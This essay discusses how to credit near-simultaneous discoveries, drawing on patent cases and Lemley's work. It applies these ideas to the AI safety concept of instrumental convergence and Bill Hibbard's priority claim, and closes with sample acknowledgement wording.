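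Someone who leads a parade every year at a Renaissance fair replied that the parade goes wherever they lead it. A more serious objection was that two people finding an idea doesn't imply that a third would have. The commenter doubted that more than about five people in Newton's time could have invented calculus, and thought that only Darwin and Wallace were close to natural selection. Nobody else published the theory in the year and a half between their joint announcement and *On the Origin of Species*. This is weak evidence, because anyone who had heard the announcement could no longer present the idea as new. But the general objection is sound, since in the example above removing A delays the idea by only 4 years, while removing both finders delays it by 14.

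Several commenters wanted to share the credit. One suggested estimating how many people would have worked out calculus within some period and dividing the credit by that number, which would still leave Newton and Leibniz with a good deal. This rule reduces the effect of luck, since finishing a week earlier would hardly matter. It would also give credit to people who never produced anything, so it works better as an estimate of how crowded a problem was than as a way to award prizes.

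Another commenter cared more about how people choose their problems. A researcher may search hard for an important, neglected question, solve it, and then learn that a stranger has done the same. The researcher couldn't have known, so the stranger's success shouldn't count against them. This argument supports praising skill and judgement, and it is a good one for deciding whom to hire. A reply pointed out that someone studying the causes of progress has a different purpose and needs to filter out discoveries that were about to happen anyway. Both can be right, because a researcher can show excellent judgement in choosing a problem and still make no difference to progress.

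One objection to treating the finders as interchangeable is that the first technology to catch on can attract the experience and investment that keep it ahead. One commenter gave the example of lead, which engineers added to petrol to raise its octane rating. Other substances could have done this, and if one of them had come into use first, it would have prevented a great deal of brain damage. If early finders determine which version everyone uses, they can matter more than you would guess from how much sooner they arrived than others.

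### Simultaneous invention in US patent law

US courts make a related judgement when they decide whether a patent is valid. An invention can't be patented if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. If several people independently came up with it at about the same time, that can count as evidence that it was obvious.

A leading case is *Geo. M. Martin Co. v. Alliance Machine Systems International LLC* (2010), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent disputes. It concerned a machine that snaps stacks of corrugated board into bundles. When stacks of different heights went through side by side, a rigid clamp pressed too hard on the taller ones. The patent covered a flexible clamp that used fluid pressure to press equally on every stack. The inventors said they had built it by 2001. A competitor independently made a machine with every feature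 at issue, and people in the United States knew of it by June 2002.

The court called such near-simultaneous inventions "persuasive evidence" that a design took only ordinary engineering skill, and ruled that the clamp was obvious. It also relied on two older machines, from 1996 and 1998, that had used air bags to deal with the same problem. The court said that the patent owner's objection to the competitor's date would have had more force without them. Judges seldom use near-simultaneous invention as evidence. Patently-O (2008) observed that the Federal Circuit had discussed it much less often than other indirect signs, such as praise from the industry.

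Simultaneous invention can't by itself prove that an invention was obvious. If it could, the existence of a rival would have kept anyone from winning the patent office's old contests between inventors. The Federal Circuit's *University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc.* (2018) applied this limit to CRISPR-Cas9, a system for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In August 2012 the University of California's researchers showed that it worked outside cells. Six groups soon got it to work in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have.

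The court agreed that this was strong evidence that researchers had a reason to try, but not that they had expected to succeed. One of the university's own inventors, Jennifer Doudna, had spoken of "many frustrations" with human cells. The court therefore upheld the patent board's finding that the step wasn't obvious, although it acknowledged some evidence to the contrary.

Work can be replaceable without being obvious. The six groups' work was uncertain and took skill, but each group was easy to replace because the other five also succeeded. All six could build on the university's 2012 paper, so their success is not evidence that the university's researchers were replaceable.

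The two sides also fought over who was first, which depends partly on when someone counts as having an invention. According to the law firm Fish & Richardson, the Federal Circuit ruled in May 2025 that inventors can have conceived an invention without knowing that it would work. Likewise, someone can have priority for an AI safety argument before anyone has tested it, but that priority doesn't extend to the later demonstration.

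Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the history of technology makes the ordinary case for patents hard to defend. The law is supposed to reward inventions that others in the field couldn't have made, but by Lemley's account, two or more teams independently made almost every significant invention at nearly the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Lemley's few exceptions were mostly accidental inventions. The main exception that wasn't an accident is the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented decades before anyone else developed a similar technology.

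These histories are disputed. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson argue that Lemley has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complains that their paper is full of personal attacks. Part of the difficulty is that credit depends on how broadly an invention is described. Lemley credits Edison with a better filament for a light bulb that others had developed, so Edison was one of many if the invention is the electric light, but perhaps not if it is a bulb people could afford to use.

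Lemley tentatively defends patents on the grounds that they make inventors race. If so, B may have mattered more than the marginal rule suggests. Suppose A would have taken a year longer without B close behind. Removing B would then delay the idea by a year instead of not at all. Racing also has drawbacks, since rivals may keep their work secret until they win. And patent law applies priority very harshly, since the loser may lose even the right to use their own invention.

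### Dividing credit for instrumental convergence

Different people stated, argued, named, formalized and spread the idea of instrumental convergence, so it makes sense to credit each contribution separately.

| Contribution | Main credit | What would probably have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the general claim about machines | Yudkowsky | The claim appears 6 to 12 years later |
| Developed the argument | Omohundro | Others start from Yudkowsky's short version |
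| Named and refined it | Bostrom | The field uses another name and a weaker argument for longer |
| Formalized parts of it | Benson-Tilsen and Soares; Turner and colleagues | The informal argument stays much the same |
| Spread it | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Fewer people work on AI safety before 2015 |

Yudkowsky made the general claim first, but Omohundro's share of the credit depends on whether he reached it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the claim would have appeared in 2015 without either of them, 14 years later than it did. If Omohundro reached it independently in 2007, the Shapley value gives Yudkowsky 10 of those years and Omohundro 4. If Omohundro got the claim from Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gets all 14. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected shares are 12 and 2.

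That calculation treats the two men as substitutes, which is wrong for people who built on each other's work. If the idea needed one person to argue for it and another to get it widely read before it had any effect, removing either would remove the whole effect. Each would then get full credit under the marginal rule and half under the Shapley value. Omohundro's share of Bostrom's influence should be somewhat less than half, because Bostrom might have found enough in Yudkowsky's version to write a similar book.

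None of this affects how much skill each person showed. Omohundro's derivation of the drives from economic theory was original work, even if he already knew the conclusion.

### Bill Hibbard's claim to vindication

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote about the dangers of superintelligent machines from 2001 onwards. In October 2019 he reviewed Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He wrote on his website, in a list of his work headed *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, that he liked the book partly because "it vindicates ideas" in his 2012 paper "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". The paper had won a Singularity Institute prize for the best AI safety paper at a conference that year.

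In his remark, Hibbard claims to have been right early, but he doesn't accuse Russell of taking anything from him. To make it a claim of priority, someone would have to say which idea the two works share. Hibbard proposed an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then acts on the world. Russell's book proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Both authors want a machine to learn something important that its designers can't write down in advance, but that description also fits many other proposals.

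Russell probably did not need Hibbard for the general approach, because in 2000, twelve years before Hibbard's paper, he and Andrew Ng published methods for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Some specialists valued Hibbard's paper enough to award it the prize, which made Russell more likely to hear about it but does not show that he read it. A detail found only in Hibbard's paper and Russell's later work would be much better evidence that Russell drew on it.

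Hibbard may deserve more credit for a mistaken proposal he made in 2001, that machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces and voices and then learn to value it. Yudkowsky replied with his example of a machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiles. In 2012 Hibbard posted a piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". Credit based on priority leaves out someone whose error led another person to a memorable argument, but an acknowledgement can easily mention it.

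### Wording an acknowledgement

A useful acknowledgement tells readers which part of the idea the earlier author had, and when and how the later author learned of it. Bostrom does the first well in his footnote on Omohundro, and the inoculation prompting teams do the second in their account of their overlap.

| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The author built on the earlier work | "We take this claim from Smith (2008), but our argument does not assume that the agent can modify itself." |
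| The author found the earlier work afterwards | "We wrote our first draft in March and read Smith's 1988 paper, which contains the same program, in June." |
| Someone else was working at the same time | "Smith's team developed this method separately. We learned of their work in August, after our main experiments, and have adopted their name for it." |
| The precursor had only part of the idea | "Smith described one machine that avoids being switched off, but did not argue that machines with other goals would do the same." |
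| The author isn't sure where the idea came from | "I may have heard this at a workshop in 2019, but I have not found a written source." |

Authors should use the word "independently" with care and disclose if they had heard that a rival's approach worked. Authors who believe they are first should say where they looked for earlier work, including older fields that use different terms. If a precursor turns up after publication, they can add a dated note and leave the original text unchanged, so readers can see what they knew at the time.
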